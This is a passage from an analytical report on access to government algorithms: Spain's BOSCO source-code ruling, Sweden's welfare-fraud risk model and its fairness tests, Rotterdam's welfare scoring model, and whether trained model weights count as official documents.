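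The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure creates a security risk, so it examined what followed from that finding. It reasoned that the cryptologists had described a danger that exists for every program, and that if this justified refusing disclosure, nobody could obtain the source code of a public system. The judges also thought that openness could improve security, because officials who expect readers take more care and outsiders find faults early. They pointed out that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the app's sensitive function.

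This part of the reasoning is sound but somewhat optimistic. Radar COVID's code was open while the app was in use, and volunteers had good reason to study it. Old benefits software may attract few volunteers but some criminals. The judges' better argument was that the state had not described the danger in enough detail, and that the danger affected a small system which the state's own lawyer had called auxiliary.

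They also accepted that the code contained no personal data about applicants, a point Civio had stressed at the hearing. A well-made program should contain none, but after Trelleborg, a ministry would be wise to check its code before releasing it.

The judges disagreed with the first court that the two documents were enough. They held that only the code makes it possible to check exactly and in detail whether the program follows the law. The number of possible cases supports their view. The decree's six special circumstances and the three groups who qualify regardless of income make nine yes-or-no facts, which can combine in $2^9 = 512$ ways even before counting income and household size. Many of these combinations are rare or make no practical difference, but a list of test cases covers only the situations its makers thought of, and the worst errors tend to be in the ones they missed. The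 code would not reveal errors in the data, however. If the tax database overstates a widow's income, a correct program can still refuse her.

### How far the judgment reaches

The ruling is narrower than Civio's announcement suggested, which said that it now applied to any algorithm or program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. In their formal answer, the judges wrote that transparency may require access to the source code "on occasion", and they declared a public right to see the code of only one program, BOSCO. A court could easily treat a program differently if it gives reasons, only advises an official, or belongs to a private company. A ministry with a specific, well-documented security risk would also have a better chance of withholding code than the ministry in this case had.

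Some of the judges' reasoning may lose force over time. They gave weight to Spain's lack of an independent authority to supervise such programs, which left citizens dependent on the code. An authority that supervised the programs well would weaken this argument. The judges also noted that Civio acts as a social watchdog, a role that the European Court of Human Rights considers when it decides whether someone has a right to official information. Spanish law doesn't require requesters to have such a role or to give a reason, but a court weighing the competing interests might rule against someone who isn't a watchdog.

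The judges suggested protecting the state's copyright through a ban on distributing the code or using it for other purposes, a signed undertaking, or a duty of confidentiality, but the order itself includes none of these. If the ministry imposes a strict duty of confidentiality, Civio could check the program but might be unable to show others the lines of code that support its findings. In Sweden, after Ramel had won access to Trelleborg's code, a second group of journalists could request it too, and that group found the 250 names.

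The FSFE notes that the precedent applies only in Spain. In the Netherlands, one of its volunteers requested the source code of Debat Direct, an app that streams parliamentary debates, and lost in court. The app makes no decisions about people, so the Spanish reasoning probably would not have helped him much.

### Waiting for the code

The judgment did not lead to the release of the code. Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that it still had nothing at the end of the year, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), written for a fund that supports digital rights litigation, reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment, with social security and the public employment services among its targets, and was mapping which authorities fail to comply. It does not mention a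 handover of the code. The files Civio has published from the case include the functional analysis and the test cases, but no source code.

Nobody outside the government has yet learned anything from BOSCO's code. The known errors came to light in 2019, before Civio went to court. Civio sued to find out whether there are more, and that is still unknown.

Civio should also check which version of BOSCO's source code it receives, because the order doesn't specify one. It requested the code in use in September 2018. The program must have changed since then, if only because people on the minimum living income, a benefit Spain created in 2020, now qualify for the discount. The old version would help people who were wrongly refused at that time, and the current one would help those who apply today.

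Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that authorities had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government and 942 in the regions and municipalities. It concluded that a right means little when violating it has no consequences. The 1766 ordinance addressed this problem by providing that an official who obstructed a request would lose his post.

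In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Civio also objected that the state had introduced new grounds for refusal by stealth during the proceedings, including the risk to security. The judges saw nothing wrong with this, because either side may raise new arguments in court. Their reasoning follows ordinary procedural law, but it lets an authority refuse first and look for better reasons later, while the requester pays for another round of litigation.

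### Who owns the program

A supplier that wants to keep its code closed has a much stronger argument if it can show a real trade secret than if it relies on copyright. Copyright stops people from copying or selling a program, but not from reading it to learn what it does. A trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it, so a single release can destroy its value.

Copyright is not among the seven interests that can justify secrecy under Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, so the Spanish ministry's main argument would have needed a different basis there. A trade secret can qualify, because the list includes the economic circumstances of individuals, a term that covers companies. Trelleborg lost because it could not identify a company that disclosure would harm.

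In both countries the outcome depended heavily on public ownership of the program. The Swedish judges relied on it to find that release would cause no harm, and the Spanish judges relied on it to discount the state's copyright. Neither ruling settles what happens when an agency rents a program that the supplier also sells to others. If Swedish courts continue to read "economic circumstances" as loosely as Ekman fears, the supplier could prevent release even if little in the program is secret.

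An agency may thus determine whether its code can be released when it signs the contract, years before anyone requests the code. A town that buys the rights to its program, as Trelleborg did, can hardly blame the supplier for withholding the code, but one that chooses a cheaper licence may be unable to release it even if it wants to. Public buyers could insist on the right to disclose, though suppliers would presumably charge for it.

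### A program without written rules

Both courts ordered the code's release, but for different reasons. In Trelleborg, the judges asked whether the file was an official document and whether releasing it would harm a legally protected interest. They didn't need to consider how useful the code was. In Madrid, the judges accepted that copyright applied and that disclosure carried a risk, but found that the public interest was stronger.

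Much of that interest lay in comparing BOSCO's code with the decree it is supposed to translate into a programming language. A reader with both texts can check whether the translation is accurate. The same check works for the invented housing agency's allowance rule. Parliament chose 40 per cent, so a line of code that multiplies by 0.35 is wrong.

The weights in the agency's risk model, −3, 0.8 and 0.5, came from old applications, and no act of parliament specifies how much moving house should add to an applicant's risk score. A reader therefore can't find a mistake in the 0.8 by comparing it with the law. This makes the Spanish argument, that access is necessary to verify that a program follows the rules, much weaker for a trained model. But the judges also wanted to protect people against arbitrary decisions and discriminatory bias, and they cited a 2022 Spanish equality law that asks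 authorities to consider training data when they try to reduce bias. A court could use these passages to order the release of a model, or of an evaluation that measures its errors, which might be more informative. The requester would have to persuade the judges that the public would learn something from the record, and an agency would reply that the public can't learn anything from a list of numbers.

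The Swedish ground is stronger for model weights because it does not depend on what the file reveals. Like the XML files, a file of weights is a recording that the agency can read with its own equipment. If the agency owns the model and no secrecy exemption applies, a requester is entitled to the weights even if she cannot understand them.

The weakness of the Trelleborg ruling is its condition about secrecy. The judges had no protected interest to weigh against Ramel's request, and Swedish law seldom lets a strong public interest override secrecy. A Swedish requester therefore normally loses if the court finds that release would cause harm, whereas a Spanish requester can still win. An agency that uses a model to look for fraud will argue that releasing it would help people cheat.

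## Sweden's Social Insurance Agency withholds its risk model, 2018–2026

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) has given that reason for secrecy since 2021. Among other benefits, it pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. According to Amnesty International, the agency began scoring applicants with machine learning in 2013 or earlier to detect fraud. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that a high enough score led automatically to an investigation. The system was the same kind of risk model as the invented housing agency's, but outsiders did not know which facts it used or what its cutoff was.

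### Three years of refusals

In October 2021, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that studies welfare algorithms across Europe, asked the agency for information about its risk scores, and the agency refused. Over the next three years, the newsroom and its partner, the daily *Svenska Dagbladet*, sent dozens more requests, nearly all of which the agency rejected. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency withheld the code, the inputs, its recent evaluations of discrimination and the number of people a model had flagged. It also would not say whether it had trained its models on random samples. The agency argued that fraudsters could use such information to game the system.

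The question about random samples matters because a model trained only on files that investigators picked has little data on people they never suspected. It will tend to flag the kinds of people they already suspected. It is hard to see how a fraudster could use the answer.

The reporters eventually asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused, saying the information was confidential. In one email chain, a senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about a reporter who was still copied on the emails.

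Lighthouse Reports (2024), in a shorter account, adds that the reporters went to court twice. Neither account identifies the secrecy provision the agency cited or reports how the cases ended, so it is unclear whether any judge accepted its reasoning. Chapter 17, section 1 of the secrecy act fits best. It covers an authority's preparations for inspections and other checks, and makes information secret only if there is reason to assume that release would undermine the purpose of the checks. The agency's staff guidance has a chapter on a different provision, chapter 28, section 1, according to Försäkringskassan's *Historikbilaga till vägledning 2001:3*. This provision protects the people in the files, so it could justify withholding case notes but hardly a count of flagged applicants. Under either provision, the agency has to consider what harm releasing the particular information would do.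 It has probably not done so, since it treats its own annual reports as secret.

### The inspectorate's copy

The Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, an independent authority that supervises the agency, had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. The inspectorate had a copy of the data it had used for its report, and when the reporters asked for it, they received the dataset that the agency had refused them. Each Swedish authority decides for itself whether it may release a document it holds, and the inspectorate evidently did not think that releasing the dataset would help people cheat.

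The file lists 6,129 applicants whom the agency investigated in 2017 and the outcome of each investigation. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The shorter account wrongly says the algorithm flagged all of them. The inspectorate supplied five versions of the file, one each for sex, country of birth, foreign background, income and education. Statisticians in Sweden count people as having a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad. Nobody could link the versions, so the reporters could not study, say, women with a foreign background as a separate group.

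The random cases are the most valuable part of the file because they show how common mistakes are among applicants in general, which cannot be learned from the people a model has picked. The newsroom had obtained models it could run in the Netherlands and France but no outcomes, while in Sweden it had outcomes but no model. It could therefore measure whom the Swedish model treated worse but could not find out why.

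### Three ways to measure fairness

A group's selection rate is the share of its members the model picks. Its false positive rate is the share of its members who made no mistake but are picked. Precision is the share of picked people who turn out to have made a mistake.

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{picked}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{picked, no mistake}}{\text{everyone with no mistake}}$$

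$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{picked, mistake found}}{\text{picked}}$$

A "mistake" here is any error in the application, because the data do not separate slips from fraud.

About 977,730 people applied for the benefit in 2017, and Lighthouse Reports assumed that the model scored them all. Men made up 43.94 per cent of the random sample, and applying that share to all applicants gives 429,614 men and 548,116 women. The model picked women at about 1.5 times the rate of men, so roughly 3,338 of its 5,082 picks must have been women and 1,744 men. The rest of the calculation assumes, with invented round numbers, that a fifth of each sex made a mistake and that precision was 60 per cent for women and 65 per cent for men.

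| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 548,116 | 429,614 |
| Picked by the model | 3,338 | 1,744 |
| Selection rate | 0.61% | 0.41% |
| Picked, no mistake | 1,335 | 610 |
| Everyone with no mistake | 438,493 | 343,691 |
| False positive rate | 0.304% | 0.178% |
| Precision | 60% | 65% |

A woman who had made no mistake was thus 1.7 times as likely as such a man to face an investigation, which agrees with the ratio in the real data. Both risks are small, because the model picked only about one applicant in 200. The real ratios for all four comparisons are these:

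| Group, and whom it is compared with | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (men) | More than 1.5 times as high | More than 1.7 times as high | 1.08 times as high for men |
| Foreign background (Swedish background) | Close to 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times as high for foreign background |
| No university degree (degree) | More than 3.3 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times as high for no degree |
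| Income below the median (above) | 2.97 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times as high for low incomes |

Lighthouse Reports had to estimate the size of each group from the random sample of only 1,047 people, so the exact gap is uncertain. If the true share of men were three percentage points higher or lower than estimated, a normal margin of error for such a sample, women's selection rate would still be between 1.3 and 1.7 times men's. The newsroom also resampled its data 10,000 times to check that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

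Precision differs much less between groups than the other two measures do, and in three of the four comparisons it favours the group the model picked more often. Governments tend to like precision because it shows whether investigators are spending their time well, but it leaves out everyone the model did not pick. In the worked example, the model's picks are almost as reliable for women as for men, yet it picks mostly women and misses many men who made mistakes.

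The same conflict arose in the United States in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. Northpointe, the program's developer, rejected that measure of bias. Under many conditions no model can equalise both precision and false positive rates across groups, usually because the groups actually make mistakes at different rates.

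The agency can't use that defence for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. Older research on the same benefit even suggests that men misuse it more. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (Engström, Hesselius and Persson, 2007) used a randomised experiment from spring 2006 to estimate that unjustified claims made up 19 per cent of women's use and 28 per cent of men's.

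The model's picks were right more often for low earners than for high earners, which by itself would make the false positive ratio lower than the selection ratio. The false positive ratio is slightly higher, which is possible only if low earners made more mistakes to begin with, so some of the extra checks were justified. Lighthouse Reports allowed for this in another test, which compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the model's picks. Low earners were still over-represented among the picks, as were women, people with a foreign background and people without a degree.

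### The agency's own fairness procedure

The agency had replied to the inspectorate in 2018 that it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". It later designed a procedure of its own, which the reporters obtained through an access request. It works as follows:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the model's picks with its share of the random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. A group that passes needs no further test.
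2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the picks with its share of the picks that led to a mistake. The limit is a difference of 10 percentage points.
3. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the first two steps of the procedure. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved. Every group passed the second, so the procedure gave the agency no reason to change anything.

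The first step is very lenient. Men's share could fall from 44 to 22 per cent before it counted as halved, and by then the model would be picking about three and a half women for every man (Lighthouse Reports puts it at nearly four). The second step has a worse fault, because both of its figures come from people the model has already picked. In the worked example, women are 66 per cent of the picks and 64 per cent of the mistakes found, so the model passes easily. A model that picked almost only women would also pass, because nearly all the mistakes it found would be women's.

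The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not disclose the results or how often the procedure had been applied. It did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected more often does not disadvantage a group, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the system had flagged them.

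This argument has some merit. The false positives show that investigators often cleared people whom the model had picked, so they were not simply following the score, as Vinge and Fjaestad fear that officials do. But investigators did not decide who came under investigation, and being investigated can itself do harm. Payments stop in the meantime, and some parents told the reporters that they had been left without money for essentials. The people with the highest scores also went to the agency's control department, which takes cases where it suspects criminal intent, while ordinary case workers allow for honest mistakes. When the reporters asked why the agency had created an equal treatment procedure if an investigation was no disadvantage, it answered that this was "appropriate".

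### What a cheat could use

The agency estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor a year in this benefit. In their 2006 experiment, Engström and colleagues estimated that unjustified claims made up 22.5 per cent of the benefit's cost. In 2012 the agency got 7 million kronor back from parents, and by 2016 the yearly sum had passed 86 million, according to The Local's *900 million kronor paid out in error to vabbing parents* (2018), although much of the increase came from stricter checking.

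The agency's claim that 800 million of the 1.3 billion is deliberate fraud is much weaker. Case workers checked a random sample of applications, and the agency counted every one with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. That definition classed nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as deliberate, while a four-day cutoff would have classed just over 6 per cent that way. The agency refused to explain its choice of cutoff, saying the answer would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud".

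The figure from criminal cases is much lower, but intent is hard to prove, so few convictions do not show that fraud is rare. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

Fraud, however common, can justify withholding only facts that a fraudster could act on. The model's real inputs are secret, but suppose that the score rose with the number of days a parent claimed in a month, and rose further for Mondays. A parent who knew this and the cutoff could claim four days instead of five and avoid Mondays. The agency therefore has good grounds for withholding the thresholds and weights of a model in use, at least where the inputs are things people can change. A list of inputs alone is less useful to a fraudster, who would have to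 guess which values look suspicious but might guess right.

Nobody can change sex or country of birth to get a lower risk score. Error rates by group are even less useful for evading a check, because they describe how a model performed in the past. The inspectorate had already published such results in 2018, and the agency declined to explain how newer ones would help anyone do so.

It could have made a better argument, which is that information may embolden people without showing them how to escape. A man who reads that the model seldom picks men may decide to take the risk. So may anyone who learns that it picks one applicant in 200, if he had imagined one in ten. This is the best reason for keeping the number of flagged people secret, but I would not give it —

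## What differs when the record is a trained model

For years Sweden's Social Insurance Agency withheld the inputs, thresholds and weights of its risk model. How much this kept from outsiders depends on the kind of model. Anyone can read the weights of a small model to see how much each input counts, but this doesn't work for a large model, so people have to run it instead.

The invented housing agency's risk model is a small one. It looks at an applicant's moves in the past two years ($m$) and the gap, in thousands of kronor, between her declared and registered income ($g$). Suppose the agency adds a third input, the number of earlier checks that found nothing wrong ($k$). Retraining would shift the old weights too, but to keep the sums simple, let them stay as they were:

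$$z = -3 + 0.8m + 0.5g - 0.6k, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The applicant has moved twice, her gap is 2,000 kronor, and an investigator has now cleared her once. Her $z$ is −3 + 1.6 + 1.0 − 0.6 = −1.0. Her score is 0.27, below the cutoff of 0.35, so the agency pays her at once. Without the clean check, her score would be 0.40 and she would have to wait.

A score of 0.35 corresponds to a $z$ of about −0.62, so the model and its cutoff together come down to one line. The agency investigates anyone for whom

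$$0.8m + 0.5g - 0.6k > 2.38$$

A reporter can explain this in plain language. Three moves in two years are enough to trigger an investigation, even if the applicant declared her income exactly. An income gap of 4,800 kronor is also enough, though one clean check offsets 1,200 kronor of that gap. The reporter can then ask the agency why it suspects a family that has had to move three times.

Governments have used models as simple as this. The Dutch employment agency, UWV, made a fraud scorecard available nationally more than twenty years ago, and officials used it to score hundreds of thousands of people. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, the scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but some municipalities kept using the same scoring in other software. When reporters called, four of them promised to stop. Once the newsroom had the variables and weights,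 it could rebuild the scorecard as a web app for anyone to try.

### Five hundred trees

Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a much larger model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model scored about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules, and the city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some of those investigated only had to send in bank statements or proof of address, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes.

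According to Lighthouse Reports' published method, the model had 315 inputs, from age and neighbourhood to case workers' comments on people's appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees of up to nine yes-or-no questions each. Training builds such trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

*Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a designer's account of putting the model online, follows an invented person through one decision tree. This person had a child before age 17.5, had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and had fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". After a few more questions, the tree gave 0.0066. The model combines 500 such numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

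In a model of this kind, the cut points in the questions and the numbers at the ends of the branches correspond to the weights. A tree with nine questions has ten ends, so the whole model has at most 4,500 questions and 5,000 end values. At 50 lines a page it would fill 190 pages, compared with 2,720 for Trelleborg's welfare code.

No input changes the score by a fixed amount. One tree might first split people by whether they have lived at their address for less than a year, then add 0.05 to the scores of recent movers under 30 and subtract 0.02 from the scores of those 30 or older. In that tree, a recent move raises the score of a 25-year-old and lowers that of a 50-year-old. With 500 trees, the effect of a move can depend on dozens of other facts, and the only way to learn it for a given person is to work through every tree. In Rotterdam, being a woman raised the average score by 0.018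 among people with children and by 0.022 among people without.

The designer printed the complete explanation of one score, 0.6661, as a single sentence with well over a hundred conditions. Every step is correct, but the sentence doesn't help a reader understand the score. The conditions also describe an impossible person, who lives in three districts of Rotterdam at once and outside the city, yet the model still gave this person a score.

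Language models are even less like the price list. They turn text into numbers and multiply these by billions of weights, none of which stands for anything like a house move. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would fill 140 million pages if printed one weight to a line. If an agency provided only paper, a Swedish requester would pay about 280 million kronor for the copy. Rotterdam's 190 pages would cost 410 kronor, and a requester could retype them into a computer by hand.

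Swedish authorities must normally give reasons for their decisions. Fridén, Ortner and colleagues (2025), in *Utredning om de rättsliga förutsättningarna för AI på länsstyrelserna*, a legal study for Sweden's county administrative boards, conclude that an authority must therefore be able to explain an AI system's inner workings to the people affected. They add that even the developer often can't do this. With deep learning, the technique behind language models, a user sees only the input and the output.

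Still, inputs and outputs can be enough to check a good deal about a model. A person with a runnable copy can change one input and see how the score changes, or run a whole population through the model and see who is selected. If an agency uses a language model to summarise applications, a tester can likewise submit the same application under a Swedish and an Arabic name and compare the summaries. She would have to repeat this many times, because the output can vary even for identical text.

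### What Rotterdam handed over

Rotterdam released its records in stages. According to an earlier Lighthouse Reports account, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the newsroom and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO could do only a partial audit with the source code, some inputs and outputs, and technical documents. The city's first answer to the formal request also included a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The city then provided descriptions of the variables, and in autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to do so. The effort took nearly two years.

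The city refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds. Instead it sent a web page of histograms, bar charts showing how common each value of an input was. In the page's code, the reporters found the rows of data behind the charts. According to the newsroom, the rows covered about 12,700 people and did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened", told its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, kept the rows for the analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

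The reporters called the training data, the model file and the code the "holy trinity" of algorithmic accountability. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that journalists almost never get all three. In Rotterdam the reporters did, but they got one of them only by accident.

Even then, the city withheld the column that labeled each person in the training data "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones. The city also did not identify the people it had picked at random.

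### Changing one input at a time

The reporters tested all 315 inputs in two ways. First, they compared the scores of different groups of real people in the training data, such as women and men. This comparison mixes the effect of sex with the effects of whatever tends to go with it, such as having been in a relationship or knowing more Dutch. For the second test of sex, they made two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and one with everyone set to female, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores then came from that input alone. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city's code did.

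| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Had not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |
| Parent | Nearly 1.7 times over-represented among high risks | 1.09 times over-represented, with one child |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

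The two columns measure different things. Being a parent raised the risk only slightly by itself, and most of the parents' disadvantage came from other facts about them. For women, however, the model's direct penalty was larger than the gap in actual scores, because something else about the women in the data partly offset it.

Setting several language inputs at once had a stronger effect. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to count as high risk as the same people with good Dutch. Combining traits produced the largest gap. When the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent counted as high risk, over five times as many as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

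This method can create people who could not exist, such as someone living in three districts. The reporters found more than 130 dependencies between inputs in the city's code and data, such as the rule that a parent must have at least one child, and changed the linked inputs together. Some odd combinations probably remained, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

The reporters also built an artificial population, because a model may behave unusually on its training data and because nobody could publish the real rows. They used a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that estimates how common each value is and which values tend to occur together, then draws invented people with the same patterns. The artificial population had a quality score of about 86 per cent, and the reporters removed 137 invented people who broke one of the rules. Most results were much the same as before, except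 that men in the artificial population were slightly more likely than women to be high risk. But when the reporters changed only the sex, women again scored higher.

The training data explained why the model gave young people the highest scores, which the model file alone could not. Age was by far the most important input, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, while this group made up 6.93 per cent of the city's welfare recipients. The city had also found some of its cases through anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men in a neighbourhood. The high scores for young people were therefore based on a small number of cases, and perhaps on cases that officials had gone looking for.

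Without the labels, the reporters could not find out whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If that means one and a half times as many hits, and random checks found some kind of violation in 21 per cent of cases, about 32 per cent of the investigations it prompted would have found one. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's accuracy curve for the newsroom, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh given those figures.

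Rotterdam did not dispute the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city said it had suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. The WIRED version of the story, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, adds that outside auditors had found citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

The release also let others run and replicate the model. The designer's website runs it for anyone who fills in its 315 fields. Versluis (2025), a mathematics student in Delft, used the newsroom's published framework to replicate and extend the model in a bachelor's thesis.

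### Each record alone and together

Rotterdam, Sweden and Trelleborg each released a different part of what an agency holds, which makes it possible to compare the records.

| Record | What an outsider can check with it alone | What it adds to another record |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the agency trained the model, and which tests its programmers wrote | With the training data, she can train a near copy |
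| Input list | Whether the agency uses facts such as language or sex | With the weights, she can match each number to a fact |
| Thresholds | Very little | With the scores, who gets investigated |
| Weights | Very little | With the input list, she can score any invented person |
| Training data | Whom the agency investigated before, and which groups are missing | With the weights, which results rest on a few cases |
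| Evaluations | Only what the agency chose to measure | With the logs, whether the agency's figures are right |
| Decision logs | Whom the model picked and, if the outcome is noted, how often wrongly | With the weights, whether the released file is the one in use |

The input list is the easiest of these for an agency to release, and it is useful despite being short. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) devoted an academic chapter to Rotterdam's system and the categories behind its indicators. A reader needs no statistics to object to the use of comments on people's appearance as an input. But the list doesn't show how much each input matters, so she may object to ones that have almost no effect. Rotterdam's list included whether a recipient was single, which hardly mattered, and the length of the last relationship, which did.

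An outsider who receives a model file cannot tell from the file alone whether the agency ever used it (last row of the table). Rotterdam, for example, retrained its model every year, and the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions shared only 70 per cent of their inputs. If the outsider also has a few log entries, she can feed the logged facts into the model and check whether it produces the logged scores. The score for the housing applicant should be 0.40.

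Logs can also allow someone to work out a model's weights. Suppose two logged applicants to the housing agency have the same moves and the same income gap, but only one has had a clean check. Her score is 0.27 and the other applicant's is 0.40. Inverting the formula gives $z$ values of about −1.0 and −0.4, so the weight of a clean check is about −0.6. Four well-chosen log entries are enough to recover all four numbers in the model, apart from rounding. An agency with good reason to hide a small model's weights must therefore consider its logs as well. Nobody could recover Rotterdam's 500 trees this way, though someone with many thousands of entries could train a rough imitation.

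Contracts are useful mainly for showing which other records should exist. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, requested records on Fraudcaster, a program that the company Pondera sells to US cities and states. Some agencies released their contracts, in which Pondera had agreed to deliver validation tests. Feathers reports that when the non-profit asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or said they were proprietary or confidential.

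### Is a file of weights an official document?

A Swedish requester must first show that the weights are a document the authority holds. Like Trelleborg's code, the weights are a recording, and under Article 6 of *The Freedom of the Press Act* the authority holds them only if its own equipment can make them readable. The software that runs a risk model shows the official a score, but it may have no function for displaying the weights.

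Two rulings point in different directions. In case 6825-24, the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) accepted that some requested files were recordings, but saw no reason to doubt the lower court's statement that it could not open them and that nobody had made them available to it as Article 6 requires. The other ruling, from 1999, concerned cookie files and global files, which browsers write for their own use. *Överklagande av polismyndighetens beslut att inte lämna ut allmän handling* (Andersdotter, 2015), an appeal for the same kinds of file from the national police chief's computer, cites the 1999 ruling as holding that the files were official documents and that the authority should release them.

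A model in daily use looks more like the cookie files. The agency's software has to read every weight to calculate a score, so the agency can open the file, and a programmer can usually make the software print the numbers. An agency might still rely on the reasoning of the court in Sundsvall, which did not have to obtain a compiler for a requester. But that request was for a new version of a program, whereas the weights already exist. Article 6 also does not require that the numbers make sense to the reader.

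The Swedish government says there are no guiding rulings on how the principle of public access applies to authorities' use of AI. The inquiry it appointed in September 2026 must report by November 2027, but its instructions cover recordings that AI tools generate or store and do not mention the models themselves.

A document that belongs to no particular case becomes official when the agency approves it or it otherwise receives its final form. A model in operation must have reached that point, and each yearly retraining would produce another official document. A model still in development has not reached it, so a Swedish agency could refuse to release the model just when criticism would be most useful.

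In 1997 a government committee proposed basing the right of access on "official information" instead of official documents. The government kept documents as the basis, as it explained in its 2001 bill. This choice matters for trained models because a requester can ask for the model file but has no claim to what the agency could learn from it.

### Weights on a supplier's server

Many agencies never have the model file. They send the facts about an applicant to a supplier's server and get a score back. In *HFD 2020 not. 16* (2020), Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) restated that an authority can hold data stored at another authority if it can access them with its own equipment. But an agency that can only send questions and receive scores has no access to the weights, so a requester can't get them from the agency. She can't get them from the supplier either,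 because the public access law doesn't cover private companies unless a municipality or region controls them.

The answer should be different when an agency only rents storage for its own model. A model that a supplier adapts to an agency's old cases falls between the two, and whether the agency can reach those weights depends on the contract. Either way, the agency has the facts it sent and the scores it received, which are records like any others if it keeps them.

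Sometimes several authorities hold the same model. AI Sweden's *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* (2026) proposes that Sweden's health regions use federated learning to analyse reports of incidents in care. Each region would train the model on its own reports and share only the weights and the corrections to them, which would protect patients. Even partly trained weights would presumably become official documents as soon as one region sent them to another. If one region refused a request, the requester could then ask another, as Lighthouse Reports did when it got the Swedish data from the inspectorate.

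### People inside the numbers

An agency that holds the weights may still try to keep them secret to prevent cheating or protect a supplier's trade secrets. Trained models add another ground for secrecy, because their weights may contain information about people in the training data.

The housing model poses practically no risk, because four numbers calculated from thousands of applications cannot reveal any one of them. A large model made of decision trees is less safe. If a branch covers people under 27 who live in one particular district with three roommates, and only one of Rotterdam's 52 young people fits, the number at the end of the branch reveals something about how the city had labelled him. A neighbour who knows his circumstances could look it up. Developers can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of people in each branch.

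Language models have so many weights that they can store whole passages from their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers, just by querying it.

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, when an AI model counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) answered that this depends on the case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting people's data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means they are reasonably likely to use. Releasing the model file makes this demanding test harder to pass, because strangers can then attack the model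 for as long as they like.

*Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a legal memo from the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, concludes that courts would most likely find that the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, including GPT-4.5, contain personal data. On that view, a Danish authority processes personal data whenever it uses the tool. The health regions' plan to share weights instead of patient reports would need the same scrutiny, because changing where a model is trained does not by itself make its weights anonymous.

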